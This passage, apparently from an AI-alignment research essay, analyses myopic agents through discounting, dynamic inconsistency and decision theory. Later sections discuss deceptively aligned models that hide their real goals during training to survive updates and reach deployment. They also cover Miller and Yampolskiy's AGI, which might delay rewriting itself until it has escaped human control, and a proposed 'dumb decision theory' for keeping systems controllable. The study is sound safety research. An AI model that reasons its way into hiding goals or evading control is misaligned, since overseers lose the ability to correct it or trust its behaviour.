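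An agent with a fixed end date is short-sighted in another way. It ignores any loss after that date but, as Lattimore and Hutter note, is still perfectly consistent. Its designer could set the date three steps away, and the agent would then disregard nearly all the consequences of its actions. It would therefore be myopic, even though it would take account of everything that will happen in what it regards as its lifetime.

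Strotz saw that dynamic inconsistency and myopia are distinct. He used "spendthrift" for a person who fails to recognise his own inconsistency. He considered using the word instead for anyone who discounts the future because it is remote, but rejected this because such a person might manage his affairs quite prudently. In a footnote, he credits a Mr Thore with observing that a consistent planner who discounts steeply enough may be less thrifty than one of Strotz's spendthrifts.

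Dynamically consistent and inconsistent agents can behave identically. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe a smoker for whom the cost of quitting grows by about 65 per cent per unit of time. If he never quits, he pays the accumulated cost at the end of his life. He weights future costs by 1/(1 + delay), so quitting one unit of time from now seems to cost 1.65/2, or 0.82, of what it would cost today, and he plans to quit then. At every later moment the best date is again one unit away, until he has less than one unit left to live, and he never quits.

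If the same smoker instead has exponential weights with γ = 0.5, each unit of delay multiplies the weighted disutility of quitting by 1.65 × 0.5, or about 0.82, so quitting looks less bad the later he plans to do it. Like the first smoker, he never quits, but he never intended to. The two men behave the same way, so an observer could tell which one is inconsistent only by learning their plans.

### Inconsistent agents that are not short-sighted

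An agent can be dynamically inconsistent without being short-sighted, so inconsistency does not define myopia. One example is an agent that at each step values only the reward ten steps ahead. At step 1 it cares only about the reward at step 11, and at step 2 only about the reward at step 12. Suppose that at step 2 it must choose between a reward of 1 at step 11 and a reward of 1 at step 12. At step 1 it plans to take the earlier reward, but at step 2 it takes the later one. It is not short-sighted, because it would give up any amount of immediate reward for a small gain ten steps later.

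This agent also ignores everything more than ten steps ahead, so one could argue that it has an odd kind of short horizon. That objection doesn't apply to an agent in one of Lattimore and Hutter's proofs, which ignores only the immediate reward and counts all later ones equally up to a fixed date. At each step it can start collecting almost 1 per step, or wait one step and then start collecting very slightly more. Since the current step's reward doesn't count, the agent sees no loss in waiting. It waits until almost the last moment and collects a single reward of nearly 1, when it could have had a long series of them.

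Strotz describes a person whose weights at first rise with distance. He would save for a large purchase and keep putting it off, which Strotz calls "miserliness". (Strotz doubts that this explains real misers, who seem to want money for its own sake.) The agent in the table whose γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 is a milder case. It is inconsistent because it becomes *less* short-sighted, so it plans to take the 10 but waits for the 15 when the time comes.

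Halevy's experiments suggest that such changes are common. Of the 61 students who were inconsistent, 37 were less patient when the $100 became immediate than they had been four weeks earlier, and 24 were more patient. Halevy found that this split did not differ significantly from half and half. The result was similar in a second experiment with 59 students, where 22 of the 34 inconsistent students became less patient. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with time preference, since a student who has run out of cash will want money immediately. But on this evidence, we can infer little about whether someone is short-sighted from the fact that they are inconsistent.

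Demski's condition also counts any dynamic inconsistency as myopia, however small. If an agent computes γ^(i−n) with a tiny rounding error that varies from step to step, its weights will no longer be exact multiples of one list, and it will count as myopic. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such errors cause little regret at step 1, where regret is the value of the agent's best plan minus the value of what it will actually do, both measured by the weights of step 1. The regret can't be much more than the sum of the differences between the weights that the agent uses at different steps.

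### Inconsistency by indifference

Absolute myopia, which has so far seemed the clearest case, fails the consistency test. The agent gives reward 2 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and no multiple of 0 is 1. This result is strange because exponential weights pass the test for every positive γ, however small, and fail only when γ is exactly 0. The agent that counts only the current episode fails in the same way whenever a new episode begins.

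These failures differ from the hyperbolic agent's. The argument for this is not in Demski's post or in Lattimore and Hutter's paper, but it uses only their definitions.

The choices that remain open at any step m can affect only the rewards from step m onwards. At any earlier step n, the absolutely myopic agent gives all of those rewards a weight of 0, so it has no preference between any two plans for those choices. At step m it may strongly prefer one plan, but this contradicts no earlier preference.

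The same holds for the agent that counts only the current episode. If steps n and m are in the same episode, the agent weights the remaining rewards the same way at both steps, so it ranks the plans identically. If m is in a later episode, the agent at step n is indifferent between the plans.

The hyperbolic agent, by contrast, strictly prefers the 15 when choosing at time 0 and the 10 when choosing at time 10. The agent with a two-step window also reverses its preference. In Lattimore and Hutter's example of the growing prize, at step 1 it strictly prefers collecting 2/3 at step 2 to collecting 3/4 at step 3, because step 3 is outside its window. At step 2 it strictly prefers the 3/4.

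Indifference counts as a failure in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem because their proof starts with a tie at step 1 and requires the same tie at every later step. A weaker test would fail an agent only for strictly preferring one option at one step and the other option at another. An agent passes this test only if its weights at step n on the rewards from step m onwards are all zero or a positive multiple of its weights at step m. Otherwise, there is always a trade that it favours at one step and opposes at the other. For example, suppose two rewards have weights of 2 and 1 at step n, and 1 and 1 at step m. Gaining 1 of the first reward and losing 1.5 of the second is then worth +0.5 at step n and −0.5 at step m.

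This weaker test also restricts the weights an agent can use. Suppose that the last reward with any weight at step 1 is reward 20. At every step up to the twentieth, the agent must then use the same weights, apart from scale, with reward 20 still the last one counted. At step 21 it can start again with new weights. An agent that always gives some weight to at least one reward still ahead therefore passes the weaker test exactly when it counts only rewards in the current episode. Episodes can have any length and any weights inside them. In absolute myopia every episode lasts one step, and in ordinary exponential discounting with γ above 0 a single episode lasts forever.

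### A single goal for an absolutely myopic agent

An absolutely myopic agent's preferences never conflict, so a single goal can cover its whole life, as long as that goal includes a rule for ties. The agent can compare two streams of rewards at the first step where they differ and prefer the one with the higher reward there, much as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. It then prefers a stream of 1, 0, 0 to one of 0.9, 100, 100, and a stream of 1, 0, 5 to one of 1, 0, 4.

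The agent maximises its next reward, as before, and considers later rewards only to break ties. It still presses the button because +1 is more than 0 at the first step, so there is no tie and it never considers the loss of 10.

This ranking is consistent. If two plans give the same reward at step 1, they first differ at step 2 or later, so the agent finds the same difference at step 2 and ranks them the same way. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares the expected reward at each step in order. Suppose its plan included a poor response to something it might observe at step 2. Improving that response would raise the expected reward at some later step without lowering it at any step before, so the plan would not have been the best one at step 1. For the agent that counts only the current episode, the rule is to compare total reward in this episode, break ties by total reward in the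 next, and so on.

No list of weights reproduces this ranking exactly. The weight on reward 2 would have to be positive to break ties, but then a large enough difference in reward 2 would outweigh a small enough difference in reward 1. But with finitely many plans and steps, exponential weights with a small enough positive γ always pick a plan that is best by this ranking. This explains the odd result at γ = 0, where the only change in the agent's choices is that it stops using later rewards to break ties.

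The absolutely myopic agent's regret at step 1 is always zero by Lattimore and Hutter's measure, however it breaks ties, because it gets the highest available reward at that step and its step 1 weights give later rewards no value. The agent with the two-step window has a regret of 2/3 in the growing-prize example, because it planned to collect 2/3 and gets nothing. At step 1 it would therefore have a reason to give up some reward to bind itself to its plan, whereas the absolutely myopic agent would not.

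Pressing the button doesn't make the agent dynamically inconsistent, even though at step 2 it suffers a loss of 10 for a gain that no longer counts. Consistency concerns only choices that are still open, and by step 2 the agent can't undo the press. It also never had a plan for step 2 that it went on to break.

Absolute myopia can therefore be stated as one lasting goal, though a designer may not want the consistent version. Suppose a model can answer honestly or strategically, and both answers earn the same reward now. A model that breaks ties in favour of later rewards will choose whichever answer earns more in future, which is the behaviour myopia was meant to exclude. Breaking ties at random would avoid this. It would also make the agent formally inconsistent again, but no worse off by its own standards.

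### What the label leaves out

Demski had his own reservations about defining myopia by inconsistency. Economists usually treat inconsistency as a failure of rationality, but he thought a myopic objective could be legitimate, for example in a system meant only to predict. He also noticed that an agent with exponential weights, which pass the formal test for consistency, can still want to bind its future choices in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor's forecast of the agent's choice affects what the agent can win. Inconsistency can therefore arise from the decision problem as well as from the weights.

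He said he would rather discuss specific types of myopia, as generalized objectives had let him do, than point to an inconsistency and call it myopia. Calling an objective inconsistent means only that its lists of weights don't reduce to one. That is true of both the agent that takes the 10 after planning to wait for the 15 and the miser who never makes the purchase he is saving for. An overseer who knew only that a system was inconsistent could not tell which of the two behaviours to expect.

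## How decisions made at different times treat one another

Knowing every weight in an agent's generalized objective isn't always enough to predict what the agent will do. The best choice at one step often depends on what the agent will do at later steps, when it will use different weights. A full description therefore has to include how the agent, when making each decision, accounts for the decisions it makes at other times.

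Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with a short game. At step 1, an agent can take a reward of 4, which ends the game, or a reward of 1, which lets it continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and stop, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

By the step 1 weights, taking the 4 is worth 8. Continuing is worth 9 if the agent holds out until step 3, but only 5 if it stops at step 2. By the step 2 weights, stopping is worth 9 and holding out is worth 6, so an agent that is free to choose at step 2 will stop. Three agents with exactly these weights can still get three different results, here measured by the step 1 weights:

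- A *naive* agent assumes that it will carry out whichever plan looks best now. It continues, expecting 9, then changes its mind and gets 5.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do at step 2 and makes the best of it. It takes the 4 and gets 8.
- A *committed* agent binds itself at step 1 to hold out, and gets 9.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that all three agents do equally well if the weights are consistent. An agent whose plans never change loses nothing by assuming that they won't, and it has no need to commit to them in advance.

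### A chore that gets costlier

Economists have studied the difference between naive and sophisticated agents in most detail for procrastination. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes someone who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss the film showing that day. She values the four films, in order, at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so her choice depends only on how much she minds missing each film. Her weights are quasi-hyperbolic with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so she counts the loss of a film today at its full value and the loss of any later film at half.

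If she didn't discount at all, she would write the report on the first Saturday and miss the film worth 3.

If she is naive, she compares a loss of 3 today with a loss of 5 next week, which she counts as 2.5, and plans to write the report next week. The following week she compares 5 with half of 8, or 4, and waits again. On the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13, or 6.5, and waits again. She therefore misses the best film, a loss of 13.

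If she is sophisticated, she works backwards. On the third Saturday she would wait, because she would count giving up 13 the following week as 6.5, which is less than 8. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore mean giving up 13, which she would again count as 6.5, so she would write the report and give up 5. Knowing this, she sees the first film, because half of 5 is less than 3, and writes the report on the second Saturday, giving up 5.

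An absolutely myopic agent also waits until the last Saturday and loses 13. On each of the first three Saturdays, writing the report would bring an immediate loss, and the agent ignores the later loss from waiting. It has made no mistake, whereas the naive agent waits because it has a false belief about what it will do later. If someone convinced the naive agent that it would keep putting the report off until the end, it would write it on the first Saturday, because half the later loss of 13 is more than the immediate loss of 3. The absolutely myopic agent would still wait even if it foresaw the whole sequence. Telling an agent what it will do is therefore one way to distinguish a short-sighted goal from a failure of self-knowledge when both produce the same behaviour.

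Foresight doesn't always help. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example, the same person has a coupon for just one of the four films. A sophisticated agent knows that on the third Saturday it would take the film worth 8 instead of waiting for the 13, which it would count as 6.5. It would therefore take the 5 on the second Saturday, because half of 8 is 4. So on the first Saturday it takes the 3, because half of 5 is 2.5. The naive agent plans to wait for the best film, but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the one worth 8.

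In a third example, someone has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. She will miss a sports broadcast worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. The table gives the results for all three examples. O'Donoghue and Rabin work out the first three rows, and the last two follow from the same numbers.

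| Agent | Report: value of the film missed | Coupon: value of the film seen | Paper: day of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 3 | 13 | Saturday |
| Naive, β = 0.5 | 13 | 8 | Sunday |
| Sophisticated, β = 0.5 | 5 | 3 | Friday |
| Committed from the first step, β = 0.5 | 5 | 13 | Saturday |
| Absolutely myopic | 13 | 3 | Sunday |

The sophisticated agent writes its paper on Friday, a day before an agent with no discounting would. It would prefer Saturday, but it knows that on Saturday it would put the work off until Sunday. An observer who didn't know its reasons might conclude that it cared too much about the future.

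The absolutely myopic agent behaves like the naive agent in the first and third examples and like the sophisticated agent in the second. How much it knows about its later choices makes no difference, because it gives their results no weight. This agent's weights alone determine its behaviour only if its decisions at different times don't cooperate.

### How much the beliefs matter

A naive agent can lose a great deal from a slight bias. Sarver's (2024) lecture slides on O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, show that a naive agent facing a constant reward puts off a task whenever the next step's cost is less than 1/β times the present one. If β = 0.9 and the cost rises by 10 per cent per step, the next step's cost always seems slightly lower, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If the cost starts at 1 and the agent has to do the task by step 51, it will wait until then,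 when the cost is about 117. For a sophisticated agent, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the loss from delay shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. When the rewards are immediate and the costs come later, as with the coupon, a slight bias can badly harm only the sophisticated agent.

Most people are probably between naive and sophisticated, in that they expect to be tempted but underestimate how much. Sarver works through this case using the example of the report and the four films. The agent's true β is always 0.5, but it believes its future β will be higher.

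- If it believes 0.625 or more, it behaves like the naive agent and pays 13.
- If it believes a number from about 0.615 up to 0.625, it writes the report immediately and pays 3.
- If it believes anything from 0.5 up to about 0.615, it behaves like the sophisticated agent and pays 5.

In the second case, an agent that is slightly mistaken about itself does better than one that knows itself perfectly. It expects to put the report off on the second Saturday and write it on the third for 8. Half of 8 is more than 3, so it doesn't wait. If it had waited, it would have kept putting the report off until the last Saturday and written it for 13. So agents with the same preferences can get the best outcome, the worst one or one in between, depending on their beliefs about themselves.

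An agent's beliefs about its later choices sometimes make no difference to its behaviour. *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) studies agents that spread a fixed sum of wealth over a lifetime. A sophisticated agent with a bias towards the present has a reason to save more than a naive one, to make up for its later extravagance, and a reason to save less, because its later self will squander part of what it saves. Which reason is stronger depends on θ, which measures how much the agent dislikes uneven consumption. The sophisticated agent saves more if θ is above 1 and less if θ is below 1, whatever positive weights the agents put on later consumption. At θ = 1 the two reasons cancel and the agents behave identically, which Pollak had shown in 1968. The result requires the agents to spend a fixed fraction of their wealth at each age, and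 it fails if their wages are uncertain.

An observer watching two such agents with θ = 1 would never discover which one misunderstood itself.

### Binding the later self

A sophisticated agent has a reason to restrict its own future choices. In the coupon example, it would give the ticket to a friend who promised to return it on the fourth Saturday. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the popularity of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence that people have some insight into their own inconsistency. A naive agent never sees the need for such restrictions, and an agent with consistent weights doesn't need them in problems like these. If an AI system tried to restrict its own later choices, that would therefore be some evidence that it was inconsistent and knew it, but we would learn little if it never tried.

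An AI system might also be able to rewrite its preferences, which people can't easily do. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an artificial general intelligence with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay). On Monday, it knows that it will have to choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. It plans to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it would change its mind, because the 30 would then be worth only 15. It can prevent this by changing its weights on Monday to 1/(1 + delay + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, as they were on Monday.

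Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why such a system might leave its preferences unchanged. Its designers may have prevented the change, or it may value its present preferences for their own sake. It could also control its future self in other ways, such as making that self less intelligent or limiting its information, so that deferring to the earlier plan becomes the sensible choice. Or it could delay the change until it has escaped human control, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite itself. They advise programmers who can choose a system's preferences to choose consistent ones, which would make its behaviour somewhat easier to predict.

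An agent doesn't become more far-sighted by making itself consistent. Suppose the agent with a two-step window freezes its preferences at step 1. It will then care only about rewards 1 and 2, and from step 3 onwards it will care about nothing. It has replaced its moving window with a fixed end date at step 2.

### More than one stable pattern

An agent that can't bind itself needs some account of how its present and future decisions fit together. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each step. Each player chooses only the action for its own step, but judges the whole stream of rewards by that step's weights. A policy is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if no player, after any history, could do better by changing its own action while all the others keep to the policy. In games that end, such as the one with the four films, an equilibrium can be found by working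 back from the last step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that endless games also have at least one equilibrium if the rewards far enough in the future have a small enough total weight.

But there may be several equilibria. In their example of the growing prize, the agent with a two-step window waits for ever if it is naive. If it is sophisticated, there are exactly two patterns it can settle into:

- It collects at any odd step it reaches and waits at even ones, so it gets 1/2 at step 1.
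- It collects at any even step it reaches and waits at odd ones, so it gets 2/3 at step 2.

Each pattern is stable. At a collecting step, the next chance to collect is two steps away and outside the window, so the agent collects now. At a waiting step, the agent will collect a larger prize at the next step, so it waits. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose between the two patterns, and would choose the second because 2/3 is more than 1/2. They say the general problem of choosing an equilibrium is surprisingly understudied, and is another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

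An agent that correctly understands its own weights can still wait for ever if it keeps changing its mind about which pattern it is following. Sarver describes an agent that assumes one equilibrium at even steps and another at odd steps. If the agent with the two-step window did this, it would expect at every step to collect at the next one, so it would never collect, just like the naive agent. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out in later work by requiring the agent's beliefs about any future step to stay the same over time.

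Demski also thought that generalized objectives need some notion of equilibrium. He considered Nash equilibrium, in which no decision could do better by changing on its own, and correlated equilibrium, in which decisions can also respond to a shared signal. But he was not satisfied with an equilibrium that covers every decision from the start, because an agent that is still learning about its environment doesn't know enough for its early decisions to be best responses to the later ones. He tentatively proposed that, after some step n, each decision should be in approximate equilibrium with the others, taking the decisions before it as given.

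Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agent knows its environment and all its future weights, so their definition can be exact, but it describes an ideal agent. Demski's definition could apply to a system that learns, but he doesn't say how large n may be or how close the approximation must be, so it would be hard to show that any given system violates it. He preferred to think of the agent as a single myopic policy that makes only the trade-offs its weights prescribe, rather than as literally many agents.

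### When the steps cooperate

Suppose an absolutely myopic agent faces the button at every step. Its reward at step n goes up by 1 if it presses at step n and down by 10 if it pressed at step n − 1. If it takes its other decisions as given, pressing always adds 1 to the current step's reward, which is the only reward it counts. So it always presses, and gets −9 at every step after the first. If it never pressed, it would get 0 at every step.

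*Open Problems with Myopia* describes how the agent could reach the better outcome without caring about the future. The agent may know that its decisions at different steps come from the same reasoning, and so infer that it probably made the same choice at the previous step as it makes now. If it refrains, it gives up the +1, but its choice suggests that it won't receive the −10. An agent that always refrains does better by 9 at each step than one that always presses. This reasoning is called superrationality, and it means choosing as though for everyone who reasons the same way.

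The correlation between the steps doesn't have to be strong. Suppose the agent thinks its choice at the previous step matched its present choice with probability p, and treats its present choice as evidence about the earlier one. Refraining then has an expected reward of −10(1 − p), and pressing has 1 − 10p. Refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55.

The agent still has the weights of absolute myopia. At step n it refrains for the sake of reward n, and the benefit to step n + 1 is incidental. Yet it behaves like an agent that gives up reward now for more reward later, which is the behaviour the button was supposed to detect.

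This cooperation is fragile if the agent always knows which step it is at. No press came before step 1, so the agent gains 1 by pressing there. At step 2 it knows that it pressed at step 1 and will lose 10 whatever it does, so it presses again, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. To avoid this, the agent must either be unsure how many steps came before, as a model in training might well be, or choose one rule for all steps at once, with no exception for the first.

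*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that in deceptive alignment, the steps would trade with one another for something like survival. A large training update might change a model that revealed its real goal. At each step, the model could give up some immediate reward to hide this goal, assuming that it did the same at earlier steps and still exists because of that. It might also gain deployment, which is unlikely to follow from any one step but which the model could value highly.

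### Why the decisions must not bargain

Demski saw the same threat to his definitions. If an agent with a generalized objective can coordinate its decisions whenever each would score better by its own list of weights, it starts to behave as though it had a single set of weights for its whole life, and the differences between the lists no longer matter. To keep his kinds of myopia distinct, he had to rule out any decision theory under which an agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

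He also excluded "mere causal trade", in which one decision affects another in the ordinary way. A milder button shows why this exclusion is necessary too. Suppose pressing brings +1 now and −1.5 at the next step, and the agent has quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. It counts the later loss as 0.675, so it presses if its later choices don't depend on what it does now. But suppose it follows the rule "refrain as long as I have always refrained, and otherwise press forever". Pressing now would then lead it to press at every later step, bringing +1 now and a net −0.5 at each step after that. By its present weights, this is worth 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so it refrains. If it has ever pressed, it expects to keep pressing whatever it does now, so pressing is its best choice.

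Both the rule and constant pressing are subgame-perfect equilibria, so the same weights are compatible with pressing at every step and with never pressing, even for an agent that considers only ordinary causes and effects. An absolutely myopic agent can't make this sort of deal, because nothing that happens at later steps counts toward its objective. It is exposed only to the acausal kind, in which the decisions are correlated but the later one doesn't influence the earlier one.

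The list of weights states myopia positively, as a goal, but it specifies the agent's behaviour only together with Demski's condition on how the agent reasons. Demski states this condition negatively, as an absence of bargaining. For absolute myopia, the condition also has a positive version, in which the agent treats all other decisions as fixed and maximises the immediate reward.

*Partial Agency* explains that this version leaves out one of the two ways a player's strategy affects its payoff. The player's actions have direct effects, and the other players know its strategy and adjust to it. In a Nash equilibrium, the player optimises over the first and ignores the second. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver known for rarely swerving will win more often, but a player who treats the other's strategy as fixed won't take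 that into account. Demski therefore counts attempts to build agents that cooperate with their copies as attempts to remove barriers to full agency, whereas myopia requires keeping those barriers in place.

### Newcomb's problem

Demski argues that an agent that discounts exponentially with γ above 0 can disagree with its future self in Newcomb's problem, even though this kind of discounting passed every consistency test in the previous section. In the problem, a transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor has forecast that the agent will take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can "one-box" by taking only the opaque box, or "two-box" by taking both.

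*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the simplest argument for two-boxing. Whatever the predictor has done, two-boxing brings $1,000 more than one-boxing would have. Causal decision theory recommends choosing this way, by considering only what an action causes.

Demski's agent is a learner that doesn't start with any such theory. If the predictor is almost infallible, the learner finds by trial and error that one-boxing pays far better, and one-boxes. Demski therefore uses a predictor that knows about as much about the agent's behaviour as the agent does. To learn what each option pays, the agent must occasionally choose at random, and the predictor can't foresee these random choices. In these trials, the contents of the opaque box have nothing to do with what the agent takes, so two-boxing pays $1,000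 more on average and the agent learns to two-box. (Demski writes "1-box" at this point, but this appears to be a slip, since the rest of his argument needs an agent that is drawn to two-boxing.)

If the game is repeated, the agent also has a reason to one-box, because a reputation for one-boxing will lead the predictor to fill the opaque box next time. Discounting weakens this reason as the games get further apart. One-boxing costs the agent $1,000 now and can gain it at most $1,000,000 at the next game. With γ = 0.9, if that game is 65 steps away, the million is worth about $1,060 now, so reputation can still justify one-boxing. At 66 steps it is worth about $955, which is less than the $1,000, and adding the benefit from all later games still leaves the total below $1,000. With γ = 0.99, reputation stops being a sufficient reason to one-box at a gap of 688 steps, and for any γ below 1 there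 is some gap at which this happens.

So the agent two-boxes each time, but it doesn't want its future self to do the same. Sixty-six steps before a game, both prizes are equally far away, so they get the same weight. The million is worth about $955 to the agent and the $1,000 about 96 cents. It would then pay up to $954 to bind itself to one-box, if the predictor would take the commitment into account. When the game arrives, it would rather be free to take both boxes.

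This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that an agent with exponential weights keeps to its plans. In their definition of an environment, rewards depend on the actions the agent has taken so far. The definition leaves out forecasts of what the agent will do, which also affect the reward in Newcomb's problem.

Demski accepts that the agent is doing what its discounting requires when it puts a small gain now ahead of a larger one much later, and that a designer of a myopic system may even want this. But the agent still disagrees with its future self, since it would give something up to commit that self to a choice. Changing the weights can't remove the disagreement, because it comes from deciding each case separately. He concludes that this is a kind of myopia, and that all generalized objectives have it, including the most patient.

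An absolutely myopic agent also takes both boxes, but it would pay nothing to bind itself for a later game, because it gives that game no weight. A test that counted agents as myopic if they wanted to bind their future selves would therefore include the patient agent and miss the absolutely myopic one. Demski saw two possible remedies for the patient agent. One is to treat it as a step towards an ideal agent with no discounting, although that limit isn't always well defined. The other is to look for a decision theory that gets the benefits of one-boxing however steeply the agent discounts.

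### An agent unsure when it is

An agent that doesn't know what step it is at might refrain from pressing the button without any cooperation between its decisions at different times. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the button so that pressing brings +1 now and −10 at every step after step 1,000. An absolutely myopic agent that knows it is at step 5 will press. If it instead assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains when p is above 10 per cent.

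Uncertainty about whose position they are in can have the same effect on two selfish players. In another example from the same post, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma with a 50 per cent chance that their actions will be swapped. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the payoffs are 2 and −1, and the possible swap means each player expects 0.5. Each therefore does better to cooperate, whatever the other does.

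A model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployed is in a similar position. It might behave deceptively because of what it would gain if its guess about its situation were right, even if its goal covers only the present step.

The post's last variant is a form of *counterfactual mugging*, in which an agent accepts a loss because of what would have happened in a situation that may not be real. The agent now has two buttons. STOP gives it +1 and ends the game. DEFERENCE gives it -1 and gives +10 to the agent of the previous episode. An agent that already exists seems to have every reason to press STOP, but this agent may be only a simulation that its past self is running to decide whether to let it exist. If so, pressing DEFERENCE makes the agent more likely to exist. The earlier agent may not need a simulation if it can predict its successor's choice by ordinary reasoning. A deployed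 system that reasoned this way might keep serving the goals of its earlier versions, particularly if it lost little by partly deferring to them.

### A deliberately dumb decision theory

In all these cases the agent's weights are as short-sighted as a designer could ask for, and the agent behaves far-sightedly because it reasons too well. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore proposes looking for a "dumb decision theory", or DDT. An agent with this theory would have to meet five requirements:

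1. It always defects against copies of itself, and always two-boxes.
2. It tries to cheat on acausal deals, and can't commit itself in advance.
3. It never considers that it might be somewhere, or some time, other than where it thinks it is.
4. It never gives in to counterfactual muggings.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never builds one.

Causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth requirements, and perhaps the third. It fails the fifth, because an agent that uses it can often foresee that it would do better with a different theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent would gain by becoming a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast.

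The fifth requirement seems easier for an absolutely myopic agent to meet than the post suggests. The benefits of changing its decision theory would normally come at later steps, which the agent doesn't count, so it has no reason to change unless it benefits within the same step. An agent that counts a whole episode has more to gain, since it could change early and benefit before the episode ends. The fifth requirement would therefore matter more for a design like BoMAI than for a system that answers one question at a time.

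Almost every requirement on the list is something the agent must *not* do. The list describes behaviour, and an overseer couldn't confirm that a model meets it by finding a particular goal inside the model. Causal decision theory, by contrast, is a positive rule for choosing, and an agent that followed it would meet most of the requirements.

Commenters on the post questioned whether anyone could build such an agent. One said the idea gave him "a sense of doom", because it meant controlling systems more capable than people by keeping them dumb in certain respects. He compared this to a wrestler holding a crocodile's mouth shut, which works because the muscles that open it are weak. The reply was that a DDT agent is dumb only by our standards. From its own point of view, agents that make acausal deals give up reward for nothing, although the reply included the concession that those agents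 would get more reward in the situations they are likely to face.

The same commenter thought that the third requirement was badly stated, because an agent can be certain of its situation and still be certain that it is in a simulation. The designers need an agent that believes that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. He doubted that anyone can yet control a system's beliefs so precisely, and guessed that ensuring that an agent follows DDT would be about as hard as aligning it. He also questioned the post's suggestion that Cohen and colleagues' design might help because it plans with only its most probable model of the world. This would stop the agent from acting on a remote possibility that it was in a simulation, but would not help if a simulation was the most probable explanation of what it observed.

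Another commenter was more hopeful about the first and fourth requirements. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, strengthens individual actions that lead to more reward. The commenter expected this to teach a reward-seeking agent to defect against copies and refuse counterfactual muggings, if it met enough similar situations in training. Training that copies whole policies according to their overall success could instead favour agents that cooperate across steps. The commenter still worried that training does little or nothing to shape what an agent believes about where it is, and that an agent that reasons for long enough may find long-term values of its own, and then a reason to stop being a DDT agent.

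## Myopia as a refusal of available gains

Demski also proposed a definition that doesn't use lists of weights: a myopic agent is one that refuses certain Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one of the compared quantities better and none worse. For example, the naive agent with a two-step window waits forever for a growing prize and gets nothing at any step, though it could have collected 1/2 at step 1 without losing anything at any other step.

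A policy is efficient if no other policy is a Pareto improvement on it. Demski claimed that an agent taking every Pareto improvement must behave as if it had one fixed list of weights for its whole life. If so, an agent whose behaviour fits no such list must be refusing some Pareto improvement.

### From efficiency to fixed weights

Demski had already published a proof of a closely related result in *Complete Class* (2018), for an agent that doesn't know which of finitely many worlds it is in. The same argument works with time steps in place of worlds.

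Suppose the agent will receive T rewards in its life. Each policy gives a list of T expected rewards, which is a point in T-dimensional space. The agent can also choose randomly between two policies at the start, and by varying the odds it can reach every point on the line segment between their two points. The set of attainable points is therefore convex.

Let v be the point that an efficient policy reaches. No attainable point is higher than v in every coordinate. The points that *are* higher in every coordinate also form a convex set, and a flat surface always separates two convex sets that don't overlap. So there are weights w₁, …, w_T, not all zero, for which the total

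w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

is at least as high at every point above v as at any attainable point. None of these weights is negative, because otherwise the total would fall without limit as that coordinate rose. And since some points above v are as close to v as we like, the total at v is also at least as high as at any attainable point. The efficient policy therefore maximises a fixed list of non-negative weights.

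Whether an agent can randomise affects which efficient policies fixed weights can find. *Complete Class* gives an example with three options worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). None of them is a Pareto improvement on another, yet no weights favour (2, 2). With weights that add up to 1, it scores 2, and the better of the other two always scores at least 5.5. If the agent can toss a fair coin between the other two, it expects 5.5 at each step, so (2, 2) is no longer efficient. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, report the same pattern for agents with several reward functions, where fixed weights can find every efficient policy if the agent may randomise but can miss some if it may not.

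The converse holds only if every weight is positive. With positive weights, a Pareto improvement raises the weighted total, so a policy with the highest total is efficient. But if reward 2 has zero weight, the agent may choose (1, 0) when (1, 5) is available.

We can't always avoid zero weights. *Complete Class* originally claimed that we could, until a commenter gave a counterexample about predicting a coin toss. In a version with time steps, an agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, and loses x² at step 1 and (1 − x)² at step 2. Picking 0 is efficient, because any other number loses something at step 1. But with any positive weight on step 2, some slightly larger x is better. Picking 0.01, for example, adds only 0.0001 to the loss at step 1 and reduces the loss at step 2 by about 0.02. So 0 is the best choice only if step 2 has zero weight, which is absolute myopia at step 1. This problem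 doesn't arise if the agent has only finitely many policies to mix.

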